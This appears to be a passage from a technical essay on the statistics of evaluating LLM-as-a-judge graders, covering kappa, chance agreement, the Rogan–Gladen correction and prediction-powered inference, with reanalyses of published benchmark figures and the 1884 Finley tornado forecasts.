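The same thing can happen with human experts. Piccioli and colleagues asked their two experts to score the model's output for 28 legal issues on several scales from 1 to 5. For the form of the summaries, the experts gave the same score in 78.6 percent of cases and were never more than one point apart, but kappa was −0.11.

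We can reconstruct the labels from the average scores, 4.86 and 4.93. One expert gave four 4s, the other gave two, and every other score was a 5. The experts never gave a 4 to the same item, which would happen 73 percent of the time if the 4s were placed at random. Agreement would have been significant only if the first expert had also given a 4 to both of the items the second expert scored 4.

Scores from the same experts on a scale where their ratings varied more help to separate the two explanations. When they rated whether the model had stated each issue at the right level of generality, they agreed exactly in only 64.3 percent of cases, but kappa was 0.40 with linear weights and 0.48 with quadratic ones. These ratings are much better evidence that the experts notice the same differences, even though raw agreement was lower than for summaries. This makes it more likely that the negative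 kappa for summaries came from a lack of variation in the scores, although judging form and judging generality are different skills.

### When every human label is the same

When people give every item the same label, kappa can't be used to distinguish a good grader from a bad one. Norman and colleagues had this problem with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,981 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. The standard loading script for evaluations with LLM judges always put the better answer in position A, so the reference label was always "A" and kappa was 0.000 for every judge.

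Norman and colleagues then randomised the order of each pair, and the kappas for the same kinds of verdict ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. The answers and the human preferences had not changed, so this is a very clear case of a weak test set. The original order would have made raw agreement misleading too, because a judge that always chose the first answer would have scored 100 percent.

Randomising works here because "A" and "B" are arbitrary names, so anyone can easily balance the labels. "Pass" and "fail" can't be swapped, so balancing them requires finding more answers that people fail.

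### Finley's tornado forecasts

A test with lopsided labels can still be informative. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, arranges the results from March to May in a two-by-two table.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
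|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6 percent of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

Finley was nonetheless far above chance. If his 100 tornado forecasts had fallen at random, fewer than two would have coincided with a tornado on average, but 28 did. His agreement was only 1.9 points above the chance level of 94.7 percent, but the standard deviation under chance was less than 0.1 points, so he was about 20 standard deviations above chance. The forecasts were not independent, since one storm system can affect several districts. But the result would come near the edge of the chance band only if the 2,803 forecasts were equivalent to fewer than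 about 30 independent ones.

Always forecasting "no tornado" is more accurate because the tornado forecasts were right only 28 percent of the time, and they needed to be right half the time to match it. But a 28 percent chance of a tornado is about 15 times the average rate, and a town might well want to know about it.

To estimate how many coincidences would occur at random, Gilbert used the same product of row and column totals as Cohen's formula, published 76 years later. Within months, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another index, now called Youden's J, and obtained 0.523 for Finley's forecasts. Early in 1885 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a third, which equals the square of phi and came to 0.142. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the Heidke skill score, which equals kappa, as 36 percent. All three values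 are clearly above zero, although the measures weight the 72 false alarms and 23 missed tornadoes differently.

The test set was good enough because it was large. Finley forecast 55 percent of its 51 tornadoes, with a 95 percent interval of 41 to 68 percent. The reference labels were weaker because, as Finley acknowledged, his 800 or so reporting stations did not cover the districts adequately. Some apparent false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

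### Changing the statistic

One response to a low kappa on lopsided labels is to use Gwet's AC1 or the adjusted kappa instead, but both can give a high score to a grader that ignores the items. In AdversaBench, the two judges with a kappa of −0.053 never passed the same response, yet their AC1 would be 0.85. A judge that failed every response would score higher, with an AC1 of 0.89 against GPT-OSS.

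Piccioli and colleagues prefer AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scores, arguing that it represents the experts' agreement more faithfully than kappa does. They report an AC2 of 0.98 between the two experts for the form of the summaries. But someone who gave every summary a 5, the top score, would have an AC2 of 0.99 with the first expert. The 0.98 mostly reflects how rarely either expert gave a lower score.

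Replacing kappa does less harm when the purpose is to check the items and not the raters. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) needed pairs of answers that differed in their citations but were otherwise equivalent. Two annotators checked 200 pairs, agreed on 92 percent and both called 183 of them equivalent. The paper reports an adjusted kappa of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918 instead of kappa. Kappa would be only about 0.07 to 0.11 if every disagreement were between "equivalent" and another label. The count of 183 supports the use of these pairs, and no agreement coefficient is needed.

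The count does not show that the annotators would have noticed if a pair was not equivalent. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence for this from another 200 pairs, half with a moderate difference in quality and half with a slight one. Both annotators preferred the better answer in 91 of the 100 moderate pairs but in only one of the 100 slight pairs. They agreed on 98 percent of the 200 pairs, and because the labels were nearly balanced, ordinary kappa would be about as high as the adjusted kappa of 0.96.

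A second response is to treat raw agreement as the main figure. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), pairs of instructors graded students' research proposals and peer reviews on 60 criteria. The paper describes raw agreement, with partial credit for near misses, as the most informative measure when one label accounts for more than 90 percent of cases. For the extra points awarded to reviews, raw agreement was 0.98, while Krippendorff's alpha was −0.01. But an instructor who never awarded those points would probably have agreed with a colleague at least as often.

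Lopsided labels also cannot explain all the low alphas in that study. On the seven criteria for a proposal's methodology, average agreement was 0.62 and alpha was 0.18. If both instructors had used one label for more than 90 percent of the proposals, they would have agreed on at least 80 percent of them. So the scores on some of these criteria must have varied a good deal, and the more likely cause of the low alpha is that instructors understood the criteria differently.

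Reporting both raw agreement and a chance-corrected figure such as alpha is better than reporting only one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tests whether judges give the same verdict on a response after it is translated into other languages, and it counts a judge as reliable only if both figures are high. When judging whether responses to 300 queries about advice and automated decisions in six languages were refusals, Command-A had 99.89 percent agreement and an alpha of 0.00, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 99.88 percent agreement and an alpha of 0.86.

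The very large difference between the two judges' alphas may be due to a single query. One stray "yes" among 1,800 verdicts is enough to produce Command-A's figures. Gemini's figures are very close to what one stray "yes" would produce along with one other query marked as a refusal in all six languages. Neither the high raw agreement nor the zero alpha shows whether Command-A is reliable. Printing the counts beside the two figures would have made this obvious.

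### Collecting more of the rare label

No statistic can replace missing data about the rare label, so the most useful response is to collect more examples of that label. The University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page, recommends balancing positive and negative cases when a study's planners can choose the mix. The gain is largest for weak graders. Detecting Grader A's small advantage over chance would take about 3,400 answers if people passed 95 percent of them, 1,050 if they passed 80 percent and 720 if they passed 50 percent.

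Sensitivity and specificity should each have a confidence interval, since each depends on a different number of items. Grader B's sensitivity rests on 160 answers that people passed, with an interval of 84 to 93 percent. Its specificity rests on 40 answers that people failed, and the interval is 68 to 91 percent. In AdversaBench, taking GPT-OSS as the reference, Llama 3.3 70B found none of three passes. The interval is 0 to 56 percent, so the data are compatible with a judge that finds about half of them. (These are Wilson intervals, which behave better than the usual formula when counts are small.)

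The intervals also help in planning a test set. Measuring a specificity of about 80 percent to within 10 points either way takes about 60 answers that people fail. If people fail 5 percent of answers, a random sample would need about 1,200 answers to include that many. A random sample of 200 human-labeled answers would include about ten fails, and if the grader caught eight of them, the interval for its specificity would be 49 to 94 percent. If the 200 answers were instead 100 passes and 100 fails, and the grader caught 82 of the fails, the interval would narrow to 73 to 88 percent, though the estimate of sensitivity would be slightly less precise.

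### What oversampling changes

If the added fails are typical of those that occur naturally, oversampling leaves sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J the same on average. It changes the label rates and everything that depends on them, including raw agreement, chance agreement, kappa, phi and the chance that a verdict is right. On a balanced test set, people also fail 89 percent of the answers that Grader B fails. In use, where people might pass 95 percent of answers, that figure falls to 29 percent. A developer who reported only the balanced result would give users far too much confidence in a fail.

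The solution is to measure sensitivity and specificity on the enriched set, then use them to calculate the other figures at the natural label rate, as in the table of pass rates for Grader B. The natural rate has to come from a separate random sample because enrichment changes the label rate.

Developers can't know which answers people will fail until people have labelled them. They can look for likely fails among the outputs of older models, on hard prompts or in user complaints. They can also select answers by the grader's own verdict, but this biases the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a team labels 100 answers that Grader B passed and 100 that it failed. People would fail about 5 of the first group and 66 of the second, so the grader would appear to have caught 66 of 71 bad answers, a specificity of 93 percent, when its true specificity is 82.5 percent. Its sensitivity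 would appear to be 74 percent instead of 89.

Weighting the labelled answers corrects this. Grader B passes 75 percent of all answers, so each labelled answer from its passes should count three times as much as one from its fails. This brings both estimates back to their true values, but it makes the estimate of specificity less precise, because the few bad answers found among the passes now count three times as much.

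Copying rare items to balance the test set adds no information, and it makes confidence intervals too narrow unless resampling keeps the copies together. Writing new bad answers adds new items, but deliberate errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A grader that catches every wrong number inserted by hand may still miss the subtle mistakes a strong model makes. Reporting results separately for written and natural bad answers is safer, even if there are few natural ones and their interval is wide.

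## How much human labelling a grader can save

Teams mostly use graders to estimate how often a model passes a test, or to find out which of two models passes more often. When human labels alone could answer the question, a grader is useful only if it reduces the number of labels needed, and a grader whose agreement with human labels is near chance hardly reduces it.

### How a grader shrinks differences between models

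The case that Collot and colleagues make for J rests on the fact that a grader shrinks a true difference between two models by that factor. If people would pass a share h of a model's answers, the grader passes

g = (1 − specificity) + J × h

Suppose people would pass 80 percent of one model's answers and 70 percent of another's. If each grader's error rates are the same for both models, Grader B passes 75 and 67.8 percent, a gap of 7.2 points, and Grader A passes 75 and 74.1 percent, a gap of 0.9 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, a team would need, for each model, about 290 human labels, 620 verdicts from Grader B, or 34,000 verdicts from Grader A.

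Machine verdicts are cheap, so 34,000 per model may be affordable. The greater danger, which more verdicts would not reduce, is that the grader's error rates differ between the two models. If Grader A's sensitivity were 1.2 points lower on the better model's answers, the measured gap would vanish, and a larger drop would reverse it. Grader B's sensitivity would have to be 9 points lower for the gap to vanish.

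### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation above for h gives an estimate of the human pass rate from the grader's:

h = (g + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a team estimates the error rates of Graders A and B from the 200 answers used so far, and each grader then passes 70 percent of a new model's answers. The corrected pass rate is 73 percent with Grader B and 27 percent with Grader A. If a grader's pass rate were one percentage point higher, the corrected rate would rise by 1.4 points with Grader B and by 10.7 with Grader A. If Grader A had passed 67 percent of the answers, the corrected rate would have been negative.

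When a grader performs at chance, J is zero and g equals 1 − specificity, whatever the model's true pass rate. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, so the estimate is undefined. In a real sample J is rarely exactly zero, so the formula usually still produces a number, but that number is meaningless.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate:

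[ g(1 − g)/n + (1 − h)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + h² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of machine verdicts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human fails and passes in the set used to measure the error rates. The correction divides by J, so it multiplies every sampling error by 1/J and the variance by 1/J². More machine verdicts reduce only the first term. With unlimited verdicts, the 200 human labels and a true pass rate of 80 percent, the standard error is 3.2 points with Grader B and 33 points with Grader A. Having people label 200 of the new model's answers instead would give a standard error of 2.8 points, slightly better than even Grader B.

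Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than using the same human labels directly on the model's answers. In large samples, with unlimited machine verdicts, the correction's variance is (1 − phi²)/phi² times that of human labels alone, so phi must exceed about 0.71 for the correction to be more precise. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or about 0.854, the value at which the correction breaks even at a pass rate of 50 percent and is less precise at any other. If both are 0.9, the correction is more precise for pass rates between 17 and 83 percent. With Grader B, it would be more precise for pass rates between about 40 and 69 percent, but not at 80 percent.

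None of seven judges met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The judges included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the comparisons all involved an old model, Alpaca-13B. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those closest to qualifying. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did meet it when judging GPT-4's answers, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. (A judge counts as meeting the condition if there is any pass rate at which it would win, which may not be the model's actual one.)

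The added noise can also spoil a ranking. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the human ranking of six models over 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data. When they used 10 percent of the human labels to measure error rates, correcting GPT-4.1's verdicts reduced the share of splits with the right order from 86 percent to 46 percent. When they used 40 percent of the labels, correction raised that share from 61 percent to 75 percent. Correction helped Gemini 3 Flash even with 10 percent of the labels, raising its share from zero to 37 percent.

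The correction is useful mainly because a team can reuse the same human labels for many models, even models with very different pass rates, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses new human labels for each model but wastes fewer of them. It has four steps:

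1. The grader labels a large pool of the model's answers.
2. People label a random sample of answers from the same source.
3. The human pass rate in the sample minus the grader's pass rate there estimates the grader's bias.
4. Adding this difference to the grader's pass rate in the pool gives the estimate.

The same estimate can take another form, with a weight w that equals 1 in the original method:

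estimate = human rate in sample + w × (grader's rate in pool − grader's rate in sample)

If the grader passes 75 percent of the sample but only 73 percent of the pool, the sample was probably a little too easy, so the estimate should be lower than the human pass rate in the sample. How much lower depends on how far the grader can be trusted. PPI++, a tuned version of the method, multiplies the gap between the grader's two pass rates by the weight that minimises the estimate's variance. With an unlimited pool, the best weight is the human pass rate among items the grader passes minus the rate among items it fails. This is 0.61 for Grader B and 0.08 for Grader A. For a grader at chance it is zero, so the estimate is simply the human pass rate in the sample.

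*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction also has this form, with a weight of 1/J. As a grader approaches chance, the tuned method gives it less weight, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives it more. The table shows the weights and standard errors (in percentage points) for 200 human labels, an unlimited pool and a pass rate of 80 percent.

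| Method | Grader A: weight | Grader A: standard error | Grader B: weight | Grader B: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human labels only** | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| **Rogan–Gladen** | 10.7 | 32.5 | 1.39 | 3.2 |
| **Original prediction-powered** | 1 | 4.0 | 1 | 2.4 |
| **Tuned prediction-powered** | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.61 | 2.1 |

With the best weight, the variance is 1 − phi² times that of human labels alone. Each human label therefore counts as

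1 / (1 − phi²)

labels, which is 1.01 for Grader A and 1.79 for Grader B. Two hundred human labels do the work of about 202 with Grader A and 358 with Grader B. These figures assume an unlimited pool. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a version for a finite one, which replaces phi² with phi² × (1 − n/N), where n is the number of human labels and N the total number of answers. If there are only 1,000 answers in all, the 200 labels are worth about 309 with Grader B.

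A better statistical method would not raise the limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can have a lower variance than the optimally weighted one if it uses only the yes/no labels. They also show that a grader can agree with people at any rate from 50 percent to just below 100 and still save no human labels. For example, if people and a grader each pass 95 percent of answers independently, they agree on 90.5 percent. The grader's average pass rate is exactly right, but using the grader doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

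### When the saving disappears in practice

The best weight has to be estimated from the human labels, and with few labels the estimation error can outweigh the benefit. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that, for normally distributed labels and an unlimited pool, the tuned method beats n human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is different for yes/no labels, but this formula gives a rough idea. With 20 human labels, the correlation must exceed 0.24. Grader A, with a phi of 0.087, would make the estimate worse unless there were more than about 135 human labels, and even then the gain would be tiny.

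In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They kept 10 percent of the human votes, or 41 to 49 per pair of models, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The average 90 percent interval for a win rate was 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, 35 to 44 with the original prediction-powered method and 27 to 30 with the tuned version.

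The tuned method is clearly the best of the three, but the human votes alone would have given an interval at most 26 points wide by the usual formula. So these judges seem to have saved no human labels.

Arawjo's simulations suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, which made each human label count as about 1.5 on average. A judge below 0.2 is not worth using. Grader B's squared correlation is 0.44, just above the first threshold, and Grader A's is 0.0075, far below the second. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, none of which the team has used to adjust the judge's prompt. A judge tuned on those labels would look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, so the method would correct too little.

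### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can at most double the value of human labels if its agreement with them is at least 50 percent but no higher than the evaluated model's pass rate. They have new models in mind, which may be better at a task than any available judge. When the task is a yes/no question and the judge answers it too, the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model.

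If a grader is above chance but its agreement with people is no higher than the pass rate, each human label counts as at most two. Such a grader agrees with people no more often than one that passes everything, so people must pass at least half of the answers it fails. The best weight is the human pass rate among answers the grader passes minus the rate among those it fails, so it is at most 1 − 1/2. Phi² equals J times the best weight, and J is at most 1, so phi² is also at most 1/2. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a phi² above 1/2 to beat human labels alone, so here it can at best match them.

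The limit does not apply to Grader B, which beats the constant grader with 88 percent agreement against an 80 percent pass rate. Its factor is still below two, at 1.79.

Dorner and colleagues estimated the largest possible factor for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. It stayed below two, and often far below on MMLU, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Replacing yes/no verdicts with the probability that the judge gave to the model's answer raised the factor somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it slightly exceeded two for a model 5 points less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the judge.

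To exceed this limit, a judge must make fewer errors than the model it grades. If it makes half as many, the upper bound on the labelling saved rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. This is plausible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where there is enough data to train a specialised grader.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer separate sets of prompts, the amount a grader adds to the value of each model's human labels depends on its phi on that model's answers. When they answer the same prompts, the gain depends on how well the grader predicts the difference between the two human labels on each prompt. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that each pair of human labels then counts as 1/(1 − r²) pairs, where r is the correlation between the human differences and the grader's. The value of r can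 be very different from phi. A grader that only recognises hard prompts could have a high phi for each model, but it would be useless for comparing the models because it would give both answers to a prompt the same verdict.

Many researchers run significance tests on the raw verdicts without any correction. In Arawjo's simulations with biased judges, tests on the verdicts of one judge with a kappa of 0.81 gave a significant result about 37 percent of the time when there was no real difference, instead of the expected 5 percent.

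Fiedler studied the other shortcut, measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another. In a simulation with a true gap of 5 points, J was 0.3 for one model. When J for the other model reached 0.6, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

The same thing happened with real answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. On Gemma 3's answers, J was 0.094 for Mistral Large (95 percent interval −0.06 to 0.25) and 0.181 for Gemma 4 (0.03 to 0.34). On Qwen's answers, J was 0.382 and 0.528, respectively. Most of the difference between the two sets of answers was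 in sensitivity, as both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but less than 3 percent of Qwen's.

Gemma 3 was the better model, with a true lead of 4.8 percentage points. The table shows the estimates of this lead, with 95 percent intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw verdicts** | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
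| **Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen's answers** | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| **Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates** | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| **Tuned prediction-powered** | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| **Tuned, twice as many labels** | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw verdicts pointed to the wrong model with high confidence, and the shared correction multiplied the error by about 2.2 with Mistral Large as judge and 1.6 with Gemma 4. With Mistral Large, the corrected estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy was 24 percent, when the true figure was 77. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful.

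Only the tuned prediction-powered method found the right winner, and it overstated the lead. Three of its four intervals exclude the true value. These three misses are not independent, because all four estimates used labels from the same random third of the questions. When a judge is this weak, the method relies mainly on the labelled answers, so an unrepresentative third would distort every estimate in the same direction.

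Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before applying shared error rates. That check needs labels for every model, which reduces the saving, and passing it doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On the maths questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, and the two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points with Mistral Large as judge and 5.7 with Gemma 4.

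## Recovering the chance level behind a published figure

Papers often report how often a grader agrees with people but not how often either of them used each label. A reader can still work out the chance level if the paper gives kappa for the same items. Rearranging the definition of kappa gives

p_e = (p_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

A shortcut shows whether chance agreement, p_e, is above or below 50 percent. Agreement exceeds kappa by the disagreement rate multiplied by p_e / (1 − p_e), so this gap equals the disagreement rate when p_e is 50 percent, is larger when p_e is higher, and is smaller when p_e is lower.

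Rounding can make the recovered chance level imprecise when agreement and kappa are both close to 1. Agreement of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.95 give a chance level of 60 percent, but if both figures were rounded to two decimals, the actual level could be anywhere from 44 to 73 percent.

### Agreement and kappa together

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* mentions a study with agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Under the kappa formula, these figures imply a chance level of about 51 percent, roughly what two evenly used labels would produce, although the review uses the gap to show how much lower a corrected figure can be when one category dominates.

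*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. A nurse and a physician compared two outputs in each of 49 cases, and the judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with their preferences 79.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.591. If these figures cover one choice between two outputs per case, only one table of counts fits them, apart from swapping the labels or the raters. In that table, the raters agree on one option 21 times and on the other 18 times, and they disagree four times in one direction and six in the other. One rater would have chosen the more common option 25 times and the other 27 times, so neither option dominated.

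The two clinicians agreed with each other on 85.7 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.715, and their chance level was also about 50 percent. When chance levels are equal, raw agreement and kappa rank the pairs of raters in the same order. Here the judge's agreement is lower than the clinicians' by three cases out of 49.

A more lopsided example comes from Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, a study of how assistants retrieve details from old conversations. Two people checked a random sample of 100 automated grades and discussed their disagreements. Their final labels matched the automated grades in 92 of 99 cases (92.9 percent), with a kappa of 0.805. Both figures exclude the one "unsure" case, so the formula applies and gives a chance level of about 64 percent.

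Knight and colleagues do not print the two-by-two table, but they report that people were stricter than the grader in six of the seven disagreements. Only one split of the 92 matches, 72 and 20, then gives the published kappa. Kappa alone doesn't show which number belongs to "correct", because swapping the labels changes neither statistic. Other counts in the paper show that it is 20. Of the 877 answers from which the sample was drawn, 651 tested whether restoring one passage would fix a wrong answer, and fewer than 50 of those succeeded, so most labels must have been "incorrect".

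| | Grader: correct | Grader: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: correct** | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| **Human: incorrect** | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| **Total** | 26 | 73 | 99 |

The grader is clearly good, with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. But people rejected six of the 26 answers it accepted, or 23 percent, which is hard to guess from 92.9 percent agreement. Five of those six answers were to the same question. Each began with a statement that the model had found nothing relevant, followed by general advice that happened to contain the right answer. The grader accepted them under the benchmark's rubric.

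Mean agreement and mean kappa over several pairs of raters give only a rough chance level, because kappa is not a linear function of agreement and chance. For the six general-purpose judges in AgentJudgeBench, Verma and colleagues report mean agreement of 79.1 percent and a mean kappa of 0.419 when the judges saw a correct plan, and 92.6 percent and 0.559 when they did not. These means imply chance levels of about 64 and 83 percent.

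Verma and colleagues say agreement rose because the prompt pushed the judges towards the same verdict, not because they reached genuine consensus. The 19-point rise in the chance level supports the first claim. But kappa also rose, as disagreements fell from about 58 percent of the number expected by chance to about 44 percent, so agreement increased by more than the judges' narrower range of scores would explain. The judges may all have noticed the same obvious violations or made the same mistakes.

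### Only the human label rate

If a paper does not report kappa, the human label shares still give an upper limit on chance agreement. Chance agreement is the average of those shares, weighted by how often the grader uses each label, so it cannot exceed the share of the most common human label. It equals that share only if the grader never uses a label that is less common among the human labels. This holds for any number of labels.

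If agreement is above the limit, the grader's labels are not independent of people's labels, unless sampling error explains the excess. Sampling error can explain only a small excess when the human pass rate comes from the same items. In the earlier examples, people passed 80 percent of 200 answers. A grader that labelled those answers independently would have less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding 81 percent agreement, whatever its pass rate. If the human pass rate comes from another sample, the sampling error in that rate also has to be included.

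When a grader's agreement is below what a constant verdict would achieve, that figure alone doesn't show whether the grader did better than chance. Grader A's 68 percent and Finley's 96.6 percent were both below that limit. Finley was far above chance, but Grader A was too close to chance to tell whether it did better.

With two labels, a reader can narrow the range further, because the two raters' pass rates cannot differ by more than their disagreement rate. Suppose a paper reports 88 percent agreement and says that people passed 80 percent of the answers. The grader must have passed between 68 and 92 percent, so chance agreement was between 61 and 75 percent and kappa was between 0.52 and 0.69. (These are Grader B's figures, and its kappa is 0.66.) The method works best for graders that often agree with people. If agreement were 68 percent instead, kappa could be anywhere from −0.18 to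 0.38, which is too wide a range to be useful.

### An implausible chance level on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues, whose "kappa deflation" came up earlier, ran one of the largest tests of LLM judges so far. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges by nine providers. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs labeled with expert preferences, JudgeBench supplied 350 in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied the 2,981 described earlier.

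The paper's headline result is that a judge with 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Those two numbers imply a chance level of about 71 percent, and the figures for the individual judges imply 66 to 72 percent. But the paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three possible labels (a win for either answer, or a tie). At that level, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

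A chance level of 71 percent is hard to explain if both figures cover the same comparisons. If ties are excluded, people and judges would each have to pick the answer in one particular position, the same for both groups, about 82 percent of the time. If ties are included, one of the three labels would have to be overwhelmingly common, but Norman and colleagues call the labels balanced.

The likely explanation, mentioned earlier, is that the agreement figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties while kappa keeps them. The paper never settles this for kappa, although it compares each judge with "the human label set" and describes that set as having three labels. The numbers also fit well. Consider a judge that never declares a tie, picks each side equally often and matches people on 85 percent of the comparisons where they named a winner. If people named each side equally often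 and called a share t of all comparisons ties, then

kappa = 0.70 × (1 − t) / (1 + t)

This gives 0.48 when 19 percent of the human verdicts are ties. That rate is plausible, because the human tie rate in the benchmark's original first-turn votes was between 17 and 34 percent. Two human experts both named a winner in 479 of the 721 comparisons, which implies that range.

If this is right, the headline combines figures from two different tests. On comparisons where humans picked a winner, 85 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, not 0.48, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.48 does not measure how much raw agreement overstates a judge's ability.

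### Balanced labels and the size of the gap

Under the formula, balanced labels lower chance agreement. Norman and colleagues claim the opposite when they explain the large gap on MT-Bench.

They also attribute the smaller gap on RewardBench than on MT-Bench to the change from three balanced labels to two unbalanced ones. But their RewardBench labels were balanced, because they had randomised the order of the answers. At a given level of agreement, moving from three balanced labels to two should double the gap, because p_e / (1 − p_e) rises from one half to one.

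The table compares the reported gaps with those that balanced labels would produce. All values are in percentage points, averaged over the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Mean disagreement | Expected gap, two labels | Expected gap, three labels | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench** | 17.0 | 17.0 | 8.5 | 38.6 |
| **JudgeBench** | 20.9 | 20.9 | – | 23.7 |
| **RewardBench** | 8.8 | 8.8 | – | 10.2 |

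On JudgeBench and RewardBench, the reported gap is close to the disagreement rate, as it should be for two balanced labels. The gap is smaller on RewardBench because the judges make fewer errors there. The gap far exceeds the disagreement rate only on MT-Bench, the benchmark with ties.

The small excess on the other two benchmarks comes mainly from certain judges. On RewardBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 93.2 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.830, which imply a chance level of 60 percent. When people's labels split evenly between two options, chance agreement is 50 percent whatever the judge does, so these figures cannot both come from the same verdicts. The difference would arise if 2 percent of the judge's verdicts were left out of the agreement figure but counted as a third label in kappa.

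On JudgeBench, the same problem may affect which judge ranks first. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4 percent compared with 95.6), but Claude has the higher kappa (0.875 compared with 0.841). These figures imply chance levels of 77 percent for Gemini and 65 percent for Claude. If both judges were scored against the same reference labels, they could disagree with each other on at most 8 percent of items, so their chance levels could differ by at most 8 points. At least one of the four figures must therefore cover different items from the rest.

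Lost verdicts are one possible cause. Norman and colleagues note that a model can use up its output limit on reasoning before it gives a verdict. They switched reasoning off where they could, but gave the two Gemini Pro models a small reasoning budget. They don't report how many verdicts were missing or unreadable, so this explanation remains a guess. They plan to release every verdict, which would let anyone check.

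### What survives the check

The spread between judges on JudgeBench is too large for these problems to explain. Kappa ranges from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, and raw agreement ranges from 64.5 to 96.4 percent. With 350 items, the sampling error in kappa is about 0.10 either way for the weakest judges and about half that for the strongest.

On MT-Bench, the same judges have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511. This supports the paper's advice to test a judge on more than one benchmark, because judges that predict preferences about equally well can differ greatly when one answer is objectively right.

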